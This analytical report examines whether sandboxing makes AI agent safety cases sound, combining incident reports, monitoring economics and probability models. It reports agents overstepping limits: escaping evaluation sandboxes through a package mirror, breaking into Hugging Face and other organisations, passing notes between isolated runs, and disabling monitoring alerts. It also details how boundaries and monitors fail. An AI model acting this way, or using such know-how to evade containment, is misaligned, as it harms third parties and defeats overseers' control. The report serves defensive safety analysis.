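Sistla and colleagues suggest adding a trusted model that reads the change and outputs a separate kind of abstract action, such as "weakens a login check". The policy engine could then forbid that action as strictly as it forbids an upload. The guarantee would hold only when the model classified the change correctly, so the operator would still have to measure how often the model misclassifies changes.

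## Whether the boundary holds in practice

Tether's guarantees assume that the kernel, the sandbox and the proxy all work as described. Any safety case that relies on isolation makes a similar assumption, and it can prove false for four different reasons. For the coding agent, they might look like this:

- **A flaw in the isolation mechanism:** a bug in the kernel or the hypervisor lets the agent's code out.
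- **A flaw in a permitted service:** the package mirror has a bug, and the agent's code uses the mirror to reach servers that it can't contact itself.
- **A misconfiguration:** somebody mounts the home folder by mistake, or leaves a second network route open.
- **An exception:** a user, or a program with the authority to do so, lets a command run outside the sandbox.

In all four cases, the safety case describes a boundary that the machine doesn't enforce. OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed such a mismatch in July 2026.

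### A package mirror that led to the internet

OpenAI uses a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models can find and exploit security flaws. In July 2026 it ran the test on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never intended to release. It turned off some safeguards so the results would reflect the models' full abilities. The agents worked in containers without direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal package mirror, much as the coding agent does.

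The package mirror, a product called Artifactory, had its own connection to public servers. From 8 July, agents in this environment exploited a previously unknown flaw in the mirror to reach the open internet, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. When OpenAI first disclosed the incident, on 21 July, it called the environment "highly isolated" and wrote that the agents had network access only to install packages through the mirror.

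The agents were looking for answers to the test and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into its production systems. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator access to one cluster of machines. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

OpenAI's limits on direct connections did work at least once. On 9 July, an agent gained full administrator rights in the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to contact the internet from there. The outbound controls blocked the attempt, so the agent went through the mirror instead. A safety case could have been right that the containers had no direct route to the internet and still have been wrong about what the agents could reach.

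Agents had also got out through the mirror before. OpenAI gives this sequence of events:

- **26 May:** Agents reach the internet through a flaw in the mirror. An internal team notices forbidden internet access at around the same time.
- **26 June:** Agents gain administrator control of the mirror.
- **27 June:** A security tool raises an alert. The staff on call advise that the test need not stop.
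- **5 July:** After the mirror stops working, OpenAI discovers the intrusion and takes the mirror offline. Over two days it blocks the flaws it has found.
- **7 July:** The cybersecurity tests resume.
- **8 July:** Agents reach the internet through another flaw in the mirror.

A single forbidden effect defeats the enforcement claim in the coding agent's claim tree. By that standard, OpenAI's boundary had failed by 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The repairs in early July dealt with known flaws but left one service between the agents and the internet. Agents exploited a new flaw in that service the day after the tests resumed.

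The agents also used the mirror to leave notes for one another, so discoveries spread between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. At first they didn't need to exploit a flaw to do this, because the shared credential OpenAI had given them for installing packages also let them write to the mirror.

Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents' access to a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary". OpenAI's reasons for the proxy were that some work needed extra software and that a proxy would reduce direct contact with public servers. Both points could be right, because if a test's needs are known in advance, its software can be installed before the agent starts. OpenAI later removed the proxy, Artifactory, from this research environment.

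### Test machines with an open route

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations.

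These models did not have to defeat any isolation, because the test machines had live internet access. Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that provides such tests, had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, and the task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information, so the models mostly assumed that the real systems they found were part of the exercise.

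Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, where the model obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. In another run, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic didn't discover any of them until late July. The two organisations it had managed to contact by then hadn't noticed the incidents either.

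A security manager at Forescout compared the two companies' incidents in TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*: "The instructions described one set of boundaries while the technology enforced another." This description fits Anthropic's incident especially well. If Anthropic had cited the prompt in its safety case as evidence of isolation, that evidence would have been false from the first run.

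Anthropic thinks that checking every internet path before the tests, or monitoring the logs in real time, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The simplest path check is to try an outside connection from each test machine. This would probably have revealed Anthropic's open route, but it would have helped OpenAI little, because OpenAI's containers had no direct route and its mirror had a flaw nobody yet knew about.

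An agent can take an unwanted action on the internet without a boundary having failed. OpenAI describes a test at UK AISI in which the agents had open internet access, and GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left exposed. UK AISI thinks the lack of explicit instructions about how the agents could use the internet may have contributed. The operator had no network rule for the sandbox to enforce, so this case belongs in a count of harmful actions but not in a count of boundary failures.

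### Which components failed

In Anthropic's own products, the standard isolation layers held, but the custom proxy failed despite closer review. Anthropic explains that well-resourced attackers had been testing seccomp and gVisor long before anyone used them for agents, so it concentrated its review on the newer parts it had built around them.

The company concludes that the weakest layer is the one you built yourself. OpenAI's mirror doesn't fit this rule, because another company wrote it. A better explanation for both failures may be what each component was designed to withstand. Engineers build gVisor on the assumption that the program inside is hostile, whereas a package mirror mainly serves developers who want packages. Once OpenAI relied on the mirror to keep agents off the internet, the mirror became part of the trusted computing base, whether or not anybody had reviewed it for that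 role.

Standard components also fail. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI escaped a container and took control of the machine beneath it by exploiting a Linux kernel flaw that was already public. A safety case that relies on installing updates promptly should therefore state how long a machine may run a kernel with a known flaw. In a separate run that day, agents with administrator access changed the network and may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure to traffic from the internet. Any check of the boundary made before that change would have been out of date.

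In March 2026, UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reported that, on the SandboxEscapeBench benchmark, leading models reliably escaped containers with common misconfigurations but solved none of the hardest scenarios. Developers have since released stronger models.

Neither company attributes its July incident to an exception, but exceptions have weakened other boundaries. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before it works there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three vulnerabilities that let code run before the user had agreed, which in effect granted an exception without approval. Anthropic fixed all three by making the program wait for the user's answer before it processes the folder's settings. The fix still relies on users to answer carefully, which the paid testers in Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment mostly failed to do.

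### A second barrier behind each service

In August, OpenAI announced a new requirement for its research environments. If an agent takes control of one workload or one supporting service, that must not be enough by itself to give it unauthorised access to the internet or to other internal networks. The difference is easiest to see from the route that the agents took in July:

- **Before:** The agent's code could contact the mirror, and the mirror could contact the internet. An agent that took control of the mirror could therefore use the mirror's connection.
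- **After:** The agent's code runs in a virtual machine, and network controls around the machine limit which services it can contact. If the agent takes control of one of those services, it meets separate controls run by the wider cluster, which the service has no power to change. The agent would have to defeat those as well.

OpenAI also bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet indirectly through another service. It reports that the new arrangement has been very expensive and has delayed its research. Many workloads involving its Astra models were still on hold in August while staff moved them to the new environments.

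The boundary could still fail even if the requirement is met. The requirement covers a single compromise, but the agents in July had already combined several flaws. The two sets of controls may also share a weakness, for example if one stolen administrator password gives access to both. And OpenAI still lets some workloads use a cache that can fetch material from the internet. Like the old mirror, the cache takes requests from sandboxes and has an outside connection, so it needs a second barrier behind it more than any other service does.

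On 20 September, a month after this announcement, a model in training reached an outside chatbot through a fault in the DNS settings. The incident shows that an operator can't treat a published design as evidence of what a particular machine enforces. It doesn't prove that the design is bad, because OpenAI had said in August that it had only started to implement the new requirements.

The coding agent's operator could apply the same idea with little effort by filling the mirror with approved libraries beforehand and then disconnecting it from the internet. An agent that took over the mirror might still tamper with the libraries, but it would gain no new route to the internet.

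### What would support a number

An operator can't work out from the July incidents how likely the boundary is to fail during her deployment. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern, and companies that have found nothing, or haven't looked, publish no reports.

Anthropic found that a model went out and broke into something in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The boundary was open more often than this more promising rate suggests, because the route was open in every run on the misconfigured machines, including those where the model never tried it. Anthropic doesn't say how many such runs there were. A single misunderstanding left the machines open in all six cases, so they are closer to one failure of the boundary than to six.

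The figure also depends on what the agents are doing. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their notes to one another. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to probe their sandbox the longer they worked. In a later experiment, OpenAI gave the models the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products, which cut their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

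It therefore helps to separate two probabilities. Let g be the probability that the boundary has a gap, and q the probability that an agent finds and uses an existing gap in any one run. If n runs pass without an escape, Bayes' rule gives the probability that there is a gap all the same:

g(1 − q)^n / (1 − g + g(1 − q)^n).

Suppose the operator starts by thinking that a gap is 10% likely, and then sees 1,000 runs without an escape. What she should conclude depends almost entirely on q:

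| Chance that an agent uses an existing gap in one run (q) | Probability of a gap after 1,000 runs without an escape |
|---|---|
| 1 in 23,500 | 9.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0005% |

These values are only illustrations, and the formula assumes that the runs are independent. The agents at OpenAI shared their discoveries, so what one agent found made escapes more likely in later runs. Even so, the table shows why an absence of escapes is weak evidence that the boundary holds if the agents rarely tried to escape.

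Deliberate attacks are more informative, provided the operator knows how good the attackers are. She could have somebody plant 20 gaps in copies of the sandbox and ask a testing team, or a strong model, to find them. If the testers find 18 and no other gaps, and if real gaps are as easy to find as planted ones, the chance of a real gap falls from 10% to about 1%. Twenty is a small sample, though, and a previously unknown flaw like the one in OpenAI's mirror is probably harder to find than a planted one.

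The other causes need different evidence:

| Cause | What the operator could count | What the count would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the isolation mechanism | Planted flaws that testers find; days on which machines run software with a publicly known flaw | Flaws unlike the planted ones |
| Flaw in a permitted service | The same for each service, plus forbidden effects that testers achieve when they start with full control of it | Services that nobody listed |
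| Misconfiguration | Sandboxes, out of all those started, in which a test program achieves a forbidden effect | Prohibitions that nobody tested |
| Exception | Exceptions, in a random sample from the log, that an independent reviewer would have refused | Exceptions that the log doesn't record |

Misconfigurations are the easiest of these to quantify, because an operator may start thousands of sandboxes and can test every one. Any estimate for undiscovered flaws will rest largely on judgement, so the safety case should give a range and the reasons for it.

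All these numbers go out of date when the model changes. Suppose the 1,000 clean runs came from a model that would use a gap once in 23,500 runs, and the operator replaces it with one that would do so once in 100. The chance of an escape in the next 100 runs rises from about 0.04% to about 6%, even though the boundary is the same. OpenAI's experience suggests that such jumps can happen. The research model behind most of the July activity probed its surroundings more and more often during one of its training runs.

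A change to the configuration alters g instead. OpenAI warns that gaps often come from human error, or from several changes over days or weeks that seem unrelated to one another or to security. It therefore plans to have its models attack its own sandboxes continuously. When an operator adds a destination to the proxy's list or updates the mirror, she changes the setting that her safety case describes, and her 1,000 clean runs took place behind the old boundary.

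## Whether isolation makes monitoring and auditing more accurate and affordable

A boundary that holds can also reduce how much checking remains. Most of a coding agent's commands read files, compile code or run tests inside its workspace. If nothing in the workspace can affect anybody until it leaves, the monitor and auditors can concentrate on what leaves. The reduction could be large, but it depends on where harmful actions occur and how much the isolation hides from the people checking.

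### An illustrative day of 100,000 commands

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A company runs many copies of the coding agent, which together issue 100,000 commands a day. Each copy works in a workspace that the company deletes when the job ends. Only 5,000 of the commands have effects outside the workspaces, such as posting a comment on a ticket or submitting a code change for release. Five of the day's commands are harmful. The monitor flags 5% of harmless commands, and people audit 500 commands chosen at random.

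| | Checking every command | Checking only commands with outside effects |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to check | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| False alarms a day | About 5,000 | About 250 |
| Chance that auditors pick any given command | 0.5% | 10% |
| Chance that they pick at least one of the five harmful commands | About 2.5% | About 41% |

The last row follows from the one above it. If the auditors sample from the whole day's commands, the chance of missing all five harmful ones is about 0.995^5, which leaves a 2.5% chance of catching at least one. If they sample from the 5,000, the chance of missing all five is about 0.9^5, which leaves a 41% chance of catching at least one. Without isolation, the company would need about 10,000 audits a day to reach 41%.

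If a reviewer spends three minutes on each false alarm, reviewing them all takes 250 hours a day in the first column and 12.5 hours in the second. Two people could handle the 12.5 hours, but the company could hardly afford enough reviewers for the 250.

A 41% chance of finding a single harmful command is still modest, and an audit would usually find it only after the damage was done. Random audits work better against a recurring problem. If there were five harmful commands every day, ten days of audits would have about a 22% chance of finding at least one without isolation and more than a 99% chance with it.

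### What the saving depends on

The example assumes that all five harmful commands are among the 5,000, and that the company either discards the work left in a workspace or checks it before anyone uses it. The second assumption is hard to meet for a coding agent, because the code in the workspace is what the company wants.

The rewritten login check begins as an ordinary edit inside the workspace, one of the 95,000 commands that nobody reviews. It becomes dangerous when the agent submits the code for release, so the company has to treat the submission as a command with outside effects. A reviewer still has to judge the whole change, which may be the product of hundreds of commands, and that takes more than three minutes. Isolation lets the company review the finished change instead of each edit, which is probably better.

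If only one of the five harmful commands were among the 5,000, the chance of auditing it would be 10%. That is better than 2.5%, but nobody would audit the other four.

The company also needs a reliable way to pick out the 5,000. The text of a command isn't enough, because it doesn't show what a build script will do. Isolation solves much of this problem by forcing outside effects through a few channels, such as the egress proxy and the shared folders, where the company can record them. But if the boundary has a gap, a command that uses the gap could end up among the 95,000.

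The false-positive rate may not stay at 5% either, because commands with outside effects probably look the most suspicious to a monitor. If it wrongly flags 40% of those commands and 3.2% of the others, the average is still about 5%, but restricting the monitor to outside effects cuts false alarms only from about 5,000 to 2,000.

Finally, the 5% is a rate per command, so Tether's false-positive rate of 4.7%, which is per run, can't replace it. If the monitor had an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each command, about 92% of harmless 50-command runs would contain at least one false alarm.

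### Why rare harm produces mostly false alarms

The table above counts false alarms but doesn't show what share of all alarms are true. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) explains why that share tends to be tiny. It starts with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick. The base rate is how common the disease is, and overlooking it is the base-rate fallacy.

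Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation that logs 1,000,000 records a day, grouped into 100,000 events of ten records each, and supposed that two of these events were intrusions. A detector that caught both intrusions and flagged one harmless event in 1,000 would raise about 100 false alarms a day, so only about 2% of its alarms would be true. For two-thirds of its alarms to be true, it could flag only one harmless event in 100,000. At that false-alarm rate, a detector that missed 30% of intrusions would still be right in about 58% of its alarms. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed intrusions do.

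He also argued that most people would stop trusting a system if half its alarms were false. He inferred this from research on power stations, paper mills and similar plants, because nobody had tested it in intrusion detection. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma, in which acting on every signal is expensive but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

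Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, since faster computers would log more harmless events without a matching rise in intrusions. Isolation can reverse this by taking harmless events out of the pool. In the example, it raises the base rate from five harmful commands in 100,000 to five in 5,000. If the monitor catches four of the five, the share of alarms that are true changes as follows:

| False-positive rate per command | True alarms when checking every command | True alarms when checking only outside effects |
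|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.08% | 1.6% |
| 0.4% | 1% | 17% |
| 0.01% | 29% | 89% |

At a 5% false-positive rate, isolation makes an alarm about 20 times as likely to be true, yet more than 98% of alarms are still false. The middle row uses the rate at which Claude Code's classifier blocks harmless commands. At that rate, a reviewer would find something harmful in about one alarm in six with isolation, compared with one in a hundred without it. Isolation can therefore make a monitor usable, but only if the monitor's false-positive rate is already low.

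The company could also use the saving to catch more harm. Suppose its reviewers can handle 250 false alarms a day. If the monitor checks every command, it can wrongly flag only 0.25% of them. With isolation, it has fewer actions to check and can wrongly flag 5% of them. Most detectors catch more harm when they are allowed more false alarms, so the company could choose a more sensitive setting for the same money. How much more harm it would catch depends on the detector.

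### OpenAI's monitoring and its cost

Another way to raise the base rate is to check activity in stages, so that the expensive checks apply only to what a cheap check has flagged. OpenAI's system has four stages, according to NDTV Profit and a Spanish-language report, Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*:

1. Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to flag too much rather than too little. It is still assessing whether they can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, which is why it also passes on a random 5% of what they clear.
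2. A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, with the same context that the agent had when it acted.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can read the agent's whole history and run code in an isolated environment. One version looks for incidents that need intervention, and another for behaviour that researchers should study.
4. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before it decides whether to alert a person.

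Each stage removes harmless activity, much as isolation does, so harmful actions make up a larger share of what later stages receive. But a stage can also remove a harmful action by mistake. If three stages each passed on 90% of the harmful actions they received, only 73% would get through all three. Isolation doesn't let harm through this way when a command's effects stay in the workspace until the company deletes that workspace.

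OpenAI says monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors (running a model, not training it), though the figure varies substantially between kinds of work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company hasn't disclosed what share of its total computing it monitors, so outsiders can't work out the total cost. A spokesperson said that OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers.

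Suppose the company in the example also spent 20%, and that the cost rose in proportion to the number of commands checked. Checking only the 5,000 would reduce the cost to 1%. The real saving would probably be smaller, because interpreting a command often requires the earlier ones. OpenAI describes a long-running model that got around a security check through steps that could each look acceptable individually. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reads the agent's whole sequence of actions.

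The company in the example could likewise let its monitor read all 100,000 commands as background but raise alarms only about the 5,000. It would still get fewer false alarms and need fewer hours from reviewers, but it would lose most of the savings in computing.

OpenAI has not treated isolation as a reason to monitor less. According to Diario TI, the Hugging Face incident began in sandboxed evaluations where OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour weren't active. OpenAI now says the incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It monitors all internal deployments that use tools, as it reported in November. It also monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

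Anthropic, by contrast, advises that users can relax oversight if the perimeter is tight, but it was writing about developers who let a coding agent work unattended in a container. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computers, so an escape was more likely and more dangerous. A company that ignores what happens inside the boundary is relying on the boundary to hold, which is more reasonable with a coding agent than in OpenAI's tests.

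### Blocking an effect or reporting it afterwards

A monitor that blocks harmful actions has to decide before the command runs, or at least before the proxy forwards a request. One that only raises alarms can take longer and examine more evidence, but the action may already have taken effect.

OpenAI's two 30-minute targets apply to alarms of the second kind, one for raising an alert and one for ruling out a false alarm. In the example, the agents issue about 4,200 commands in the hour that the two targets add up to, and about 210 of those commands have outside effects. Only some of those would come from the agent that caused the alert, but a single public comment could leak a customer's address.

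Isolation makes blocking more practical because fewer commands have to wait for a verdict. If a check takes two seconds, checking every command would delay the agents by a total of about 56 hours a day, while checking only the 5,000 would delay them by less than three hours.

False alarms do more harm when the monitor can block actions. A false report takes a reviewer's time, but a false block also stops useful work until somebody lifts it. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends live monitoring that misses as little as possible, together with priority alerts that automatically pause a run. One detector could hardly do both, because if it were set to miss very little, it would keep pausing harmless runs. It makes more sense to use a sensitive detector to choose what to investigate, and to pause a run only when later checks confirm the alarm.

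OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model makes a false block easier to undo because it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if nothing is wrong. OpenAI tested the system by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt less often. The system still relies on users to examine the alerts, but the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment became less careful as they saw more prompts.

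Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Automatic approval saves them from reading every command, but it requires them to notice when the agent goes off track. Anthropic expects this to become harder as agents write more ambitious commands and work in groups.

### What a virtual machine hides

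Many companies install endpoint detection software on their computers to watch for signs of an intrusion. When corporate security teams evaluated Cowork, they asked Anthropic why this software couldn't inspect activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic answered that the isolation that contained Claude also kept the security software out. The software could detect only a single hypervisor process.

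The event logs that Cowork's administrators can export afterwards are sufficient for some purposes. An auditor can use them to sample 500 commands at the end of the day, and an investigator can reconstruct how a faulty code change came about. But nobody can use them to stop an action the agent has already taken, such as posting a comment. The logs also contain only what their designers chose to record.

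Live monitoring can also catch hidden instructions in a web page or a tool's output before the agent reads them. Anthropic prefers it to logs for this purpose, even though it adds a delay and misses some attacks. To limit the delay and cost, Anthropic suggests using a small, fast model.

The loss of visibility matters in the example because early signs of an escape attempt would be among the hidden commands, which are mostly the 95,000 that the company wanted to ignore. If an agent repeatedly tries to open forbidden files or reach forbidden servers, the boundary may stop every attempt before any harm is done, but the denials could still be a useful warning, especially if they are rare in ordinary work. They may become less distinctive as models become more persistent. OpenAI found that earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, while its long-running model often kept trying.

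Anthropic gave up some isolation partly to make Cowork easier to audit. Cowork uses small local servers to connect the agent to other software, and Anthropic first ran them inside the virtual machine. They were harder to audit there, broke when the virtual machine was updated, and couldn't reach some programs on the user's computer. Anthropic moved them outside, where administrators decide which ones to allow, as they would with other software.

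### Where the monitor and its logs belong

A monitor inside the virtual machine would restore visibility, but an agent that gained administrator rights there could switch the monitor off or edit its records. Agents have already tampered with monitoring in other settings. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that OpenAI's agents weakened an internal monitoring system and turned off its alerts during two internal coding tasks. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation and was assessing whether its models tended to avoid monitoring more generally.

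An operator can protect the monitor without settling that question. Anderson's requirement that nobody can tamper with a reference monitor is a good rule here too. The agent's code and accounts should not be able to change the monitor's program, settings, alerts or logs. If the agent's job is to edit the monitoring software, it can work on a copy, and a person can approve the changes before they take effect.

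Each possible position outside the virtual machine gives only part of the picture:

| Position of the monitor | What it can record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the virtual machine | Commands, processes and file changes | An agent with administrator rights can disable it |
| In the agent's runtime, outside the machine | The model's text, its tool calls and the results | It can't follow what a script does after it starts |
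| On the host, at the shared workspace | Changes to the files in the workspace | It misses files elsewhere in the machine |
| At an egress proxy outside the machine | Requests that leave the machine | It can't read encrypted contents unless it decrypts them |

Combining these works better than using any one alone. The operator can keep the detailed record from inside the machine and compare it with the records made outside. If the proxy forwarded a request that doesn't appear in the inside log, someone should find out why. The fourth stage of OpenAI's pipeline similarly checks transcripts against network logs.

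Logs should also leave the virtual machine as soon as the monitor writes them. Write-once storage, which OpenAI recommends, then prevents later edits. An agent that controlled the machine could still send false entries, so this storage protects true entries but doesn't guarantee that every entry is true. The control that stops an agent needs the same protection as the log. IT之家 reports that OpenAI built Control Room into the infrastructure that runs its models, so a shutdown doesn't depend on each research task stopping itself.

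Cowork's repaired proxy runs inside the virtual machine because moving a control outside can leave it with less information. An operator facing this choice could have the inner proxy mark each request and a simpler outer proxy reject any request without a mark. The outer proxy would then block traffic that bypassed the inner one. However, an agent that took over the inner proxy could forge the marks.

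The people and models that read the logs also need some protection, because logs can contain text written by an attacker. After Anthropic's phishing exercise in February, staff shared the malicious prompt in the company's Slack. Someone then pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, so staff added a distinctive string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked it up. A monitor that is itself a language model could likewise find instructions in the logs it reviews, so it should have only the access it needs to read them and raise an alarm.

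### A direct test

Experiments are needed to show whether a monitor performs better when the agent is isolated. The 84% fall in Claude Code's permission prompts doesn't show this, because it measures only interruptions. A small study posted on an online forum in 2026 reported higher measured safety when a monitored agent worked in a sandbox, at least on tasks that needed the network.

Higher safety can have two causes, however. The boundary may stop some harmful actions outright, or the monitor may become better at judging those that remain. To tell them apart, researchers would have to run the same agent on the same jobs, with the same harmful side tasks, both with and without isolation. Several other things would have to stay the same:

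- the monitor model and its instructions;
- the budget for computing and for reviewers' time;
- the definition of harm, and the unit in which researchers count alarms;
- the share of legitimate jobs that the agent completes.

Job completion matters because an agent that can do almost nothing will look very safe. If isolation prevented some of the jobs, the researchers would have to widen the boundary until completion was about equal with and without isolation, or else report the lost work as a drawback.

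The researchers would separately count the actions that the boundary blocked, then compare how often the monitor missed harmful actions that remained possible in both conditions. They would adjust the monitor's sensitivity in each condition so that its alarms required the same amount of review. The agent would also need time to adapt to the boundary, because an agent that loses one route to its goal may choose another that is easier or harder for the monitor to recognise. The researchers would also have to count harm left in the workspace, such as the rewritten login check.

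If isolation cut the monitor's miss rate from 20% to 10%, such a test would need about 200 independent harmful actions in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Planting that many would make harm far more common in the test than in ordinary use, so the share of alarms that were true would be much too high. Researchers would have to measure the miss rate and the false-positive rate separately, then combine them with a realistic base rate of harmful actions, as Axelsson did for his imaginary installation.

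## How the two layers' failure probabilities combine

If the coding agent's operator multiplies her monitor's measured miss rate by her estimate of how often the boundary fails, the result will usually understate the chance of harm. For example, if the boundary lets through 1% of what it should block and the monitor misses 10% of harmful actions, the product is 0.1%. The actual chance is usually higher because the boundary doesn't stop harmful actions that its rules permit, so only the monitor can catch those. Whatever defeats the boundary may also make the monitor more likely to miss harmful actions.

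### Forbidden and permitted attempts

Consider a single attempt by the agent to do something harmful, whether by design or by mistake. The chance that it succeeds depends on four quantities:

- f, the share of harmful attempts that the boundary forbids;
- b, the share of forbidden attempts that get through the boundary anyway;
- m1, the monitor's miss rate on forbidden attempts that have got through;
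- m2, the monitor's miss rate on harmful actions that the boundary permits.

A forbidden attempt does harm only if the boundary fails and the monitor then misses it, which has probability b·m1. A permitted attempt does harm whenever the monitor misses it, which has probability m2. Weighting each by its share of attempts gives

P(harm given an attempt) = f·b·m1 + (1 − f)·m2.

This report derives the formula from the basic rules of probability; it is not a published result, and the coding agent's numbers are illustrative. With f = 0.9, b = 0.01, m1 = 0.5 and m2 = 0.1, the chance of harm is 0.0045 + 0.01 = 0.0145. The simple product, 0.001, is too low by a factor of more than 14.

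| Change to these values | Chance that an attempt does harm |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0145 |
| The boundary never fails (b = 0) | 0.0100 |
| The boundary forbids half of the harmful attempts it used to permit (f = 0.95) | 0.0098 |
| The monitor misses half as many permitted harmful actions (m2 = 0.05) | 0.0095 |
| The agent tries only permitted actions (f = 0) | 0.1000 |

Halving the monitor's misses on permitted actions helps slightly more than making the boundary perfect, but this comparison weights all harms equally. If a forbidden harm, such as the theft of cloud credentials, does 100 times as much damage as a permitted one, forbidden attempts account for about 98% of the expected loss, and the operator should work on the boundary first.

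The formula also treats f as fixed, although f depends on what the agent tries. An agent that knows the boundary and always chooses permitted actions faces only the monitor, so its chance of success is m2, or 0.1. More generally, an agent that picks its best route succeeds with probability b·m1 (0.005 here) or m2, whichever is larger.

Against such an agent, isolation lowers the chance of harm only if it removes the route on which the monitor is weakest. Suppose that, without isolation, the monitor would miss 30% of uploads to unknown servers and 10% of leaks in comments. Reliably blocking the uploads would cut the agent's best chance of evading the monitor from 30% to 10%. If the miss rates were swapped, the agent would have used comments anyway, and blocking uploads would leave its best chance at 30%, though it might still limit how much data the agent could take.

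### When the hard cases coincide

In the formula, m1 is the monitor's miss rate when the boundary has already failed. Operators will rarely have measured this, because they see few boundary failures. If they use the miss rate from ordinary tests instead, they could underestimate m1, because the attempts that get past a boundary may be unusually hard to recognise.

Nuclear engineers have met the same problem in reactor protection systems with two channels, either of which can shut the reactor down. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of ‘difficulty’ variation on the probability of coincident failure*, explain it using the "difficulty" of a demand (an occasion when the system has to act), which is the probability that a channel fails on that demand. If the demands that are difficult for one channel also tend to be difficult for the other, the probability that both fail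 together is higher than the product of their average failure rates.

Suppose the coding agent's monitor misses 5% of crude forbidden attempts, which make up nine-tenths of the total, and 55% of disguised ones, which make up the rest. Its average miss rate is then 10%. Suppose also that the boundary lets through 1% of all forbidden attempts. If it lets through crude and disguised attempts at the same rate, the chance that both layers fail is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. If it lets through only disguised attempts, the chance is 0.01 × 0.55 = 0.0055.

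Bishop and colleagues find the second figure, the worst case, in the same way. They assign as many of one channel's failures as possible to the type of demand on which the other channel is weakest, then to the next weakest type, until none are left. Their reactor had fewer than 20 types of demand, and engineers had already estimated how often the hardware failed on each. An operator has no such complete list of the ways an agent might do harm. Effect types could serve as a rough substitute, but Bishop and colleagues warn that their worst case is too optimistic if difficulty varies within a type, as it does for example with leaks in comments, which range from pasted records to subtle hints.

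Multiplying the two layers' failure probabilities works if one layer is equally likely to miss every kind of forbidden attempt. If the monitor missed exactly 10% of each kind, for example, it wouldn't matter which kinds got through the boundary, but few monitors are likely to be that consistent.

### A safeguard that may be perfect

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) justifies multiplication in another way, developed from work on Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant. The plant's main protection system ran about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that the code had no faults. The backup system was hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might have argued that its design had no faults.

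Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a randomly selected demand, and pB the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The bound follows in four steps:

1. If A succeeds, or if B is perfect, the system can't fail. A system failure therefore requires both that A fails and that B is imperfect.
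2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, which is that it fails whenever A does. The probability of system failure is then at most P(A fails and B is imperfect).
3. By the definition of conditional probability, this equals P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × pB.
4. Whether B has a flaw somewhere in its design says nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The first factor is therefore just pA.

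So the probability of system failure is at most pA × pB. This bound holds even if some demands are harder than others, because pB describes B's whole design and, unlike a failure rate, can't vary from one demand to another.

The proof depends on several conditions:

- either channel can make the system safe without the other;
- demands arise at random, in the proportions found in real use;
- a perfect B never has a critical failure, whatever its written specification says;
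- the channels share almost no machinery;
- the assessor knows pA and pB.

### Whether isolation can be the possibly perfect channel

For the coding agent, the boundary would have to be B and the monitor A. The first condition already limits the bound to forbidden attempts, because the boundary can't stop permitted ones. At best, the operator can replace the first term of her formula with f·pB·pA, where pA is the monitor's miss rate on forbidden attempts. The second term, (1 − f)·m2, doesn't change.

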